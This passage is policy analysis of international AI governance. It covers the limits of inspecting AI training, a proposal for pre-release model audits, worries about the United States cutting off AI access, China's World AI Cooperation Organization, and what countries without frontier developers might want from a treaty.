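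McGuire's point resembles Kokeyev and Androsov's explanation of Soviet policy, that the weaker side refused inspectors while it was catching up. The Soviet case also shows that experts' expectations can quickly become outdated, since few people in 1984 would have predicted American monitors at Votkinsk four years later. But the Soviet shift needed a new leader with different priorities, and neither Trump nor Xi has shown any sign of wanting foreign inspectors.

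Some scholars propose shifting the talks from sites to products. *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Abiri, 2026), published in the Chinese news outlet Caixin, proposes that the talks next cover what developers must do before they release a system. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) gives a fuller plan, in which a neutral technical body would write standards on cybersecurity, biological weapons and loss of human control, and authorised auditors would test every model against them before release. The United States could require websites that distribute open models, such as Hugging Face, to host foreign models only if they had passed. China might adopt a similar system or rely on the American one.

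MacCarthy's plan would avoid most of the conflict with sovereignty, because an auditor can test a finished model without seeing the data centre that trained it. It would also cover Chinese open models, which American law cannot regulate where they are developed. However, it would miss models that a developer or an army never released. China would also be unlikely to "piggy-back", in MacCarthy's words, on an American certification system unless it had helped write the standards.

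### France, the UN and a new organisation in Shanghai

Other governments have said more about losing access to AI than about inspecting it. At the G7 summit in June 2026, days after the American order that cut off two Anthropic models, President Macron had lunch with Trump and the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI. According to the National Law Review, he warned that if the United States could "turn off the switch" overnight, it would harm both the American companies and the economies that relied on them.

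Countries that want AI the United States cannot switch off have few alternatives. About nine-tenths of the computing power behind frontier models is in American or Chinese hands, according to the National Law Review. Many "sovereign" models are adaptations of American or Chinese ones. The United Arab Emirates built its K2 Think model on Alibaba's Qwen, and Singapore moved its main national model to a Qwen base. A government can keep running such a model if relations with the supplier break down, because it has the weights, but it will depend on the same suppliers for the next generation.

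China has made the most direct offer to these countries. In July 2026, 29 countries, including Russia and Pakistan, signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, where it will be based. It aims to promote open-source collaboration, narrow digital divides and make AI safe and accessible, according to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026). At the conference where they signed, Xi said that AI should be "a symphony of international cooperation" instead of one country's solo performance, and warned of "new historical injustices".

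Zweifel-Keegan, who runs the Washington office of a privacy professionals' association, describes the offer to developing countries as a promise of absolute control over their digital infrastructure. He doubts they will get it, because adopting Chinese models also means adopting the technical standards and hardware that suit them. His scepticism is reasonable, though a country that downloads an open model has more control than one that rents access to a closed model. None of the aims he lists involves inspection, and an organisation that attracts members by promising them control would find it awkward to send inspectors into their data centres.

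The United States has its own group, Pax Silica, whose 24 signatories cooperate on supplies of chips and critical minerals. It doesn't inspect AI training either. The two groups could divide countries into those that buy from American suppliers and those that buy from Chinese ones before anyone has negotiated common rules.

The UN has the widest membership but little power over AI. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel summarises research without prescribing policy, covers only non-military AI and has no inspectors. Even so, the United States voted against the list of panel members in February 2026. It would presumably object more strongly to a UN agency entering its data centres.

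### What would countries without frontier developers want in return?

Most countries have no frontier training runs to limit, but they would still matter to an agreement. A developer could move its training to one that had not joined, and some of them have something the United States and China need. Malaysia hosts data centres, the Netherlands makes the lithography machines used to produce advanced chips, and almost every country is a potential customer. These governments would probably ask for reliable access to AI, a share of its benefits, and duties that also applied to the United States and China.

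Macron's complaint was about access. The most dependable form of access today is a downloaded open-weight model, because no government can withdraw it. An agreement that stopped developers from publishing the strongest models would take this option away, so importing countries would want something in exchange. Supplier states could promise to keep online services running and to give notice before restricting them. The June order shows how little importing countries can rely on a service without such a promise. MacCarthy thinks the order will also make it hard for Washington to persuade other countries to give up Chinese models.

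The benefits could include chips, computing time and training for local engineers, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty offered help with civilian nuclear power. Harack and colleagues judged that agreements to share chips or pool resources could be verified today, apart from the political risk of misuse. States could therefore deliver these benefits years before they could verify limits on training. That order would help to recruit members, but suppliers would give up their best bargaining tool early. They could keep some leverage by renting out computing time instead of handing over chips, though recipients would then depend on another technology that a supplier could cut off.

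Equal duties would burden the United States and China heavily but these countries very little, since a state without large data centres has hardly anything to inspect. After decades of unequal nuclear safeguards, many governments would be unlikely to accept a treaty that let only the United States and China block inspections of their own sites.

Smaller countries could also ask to supply the inspectors. That would give them a real part in the system, and it might suit China and the United States, because neither country's officials would have to enter the other's laboratories.
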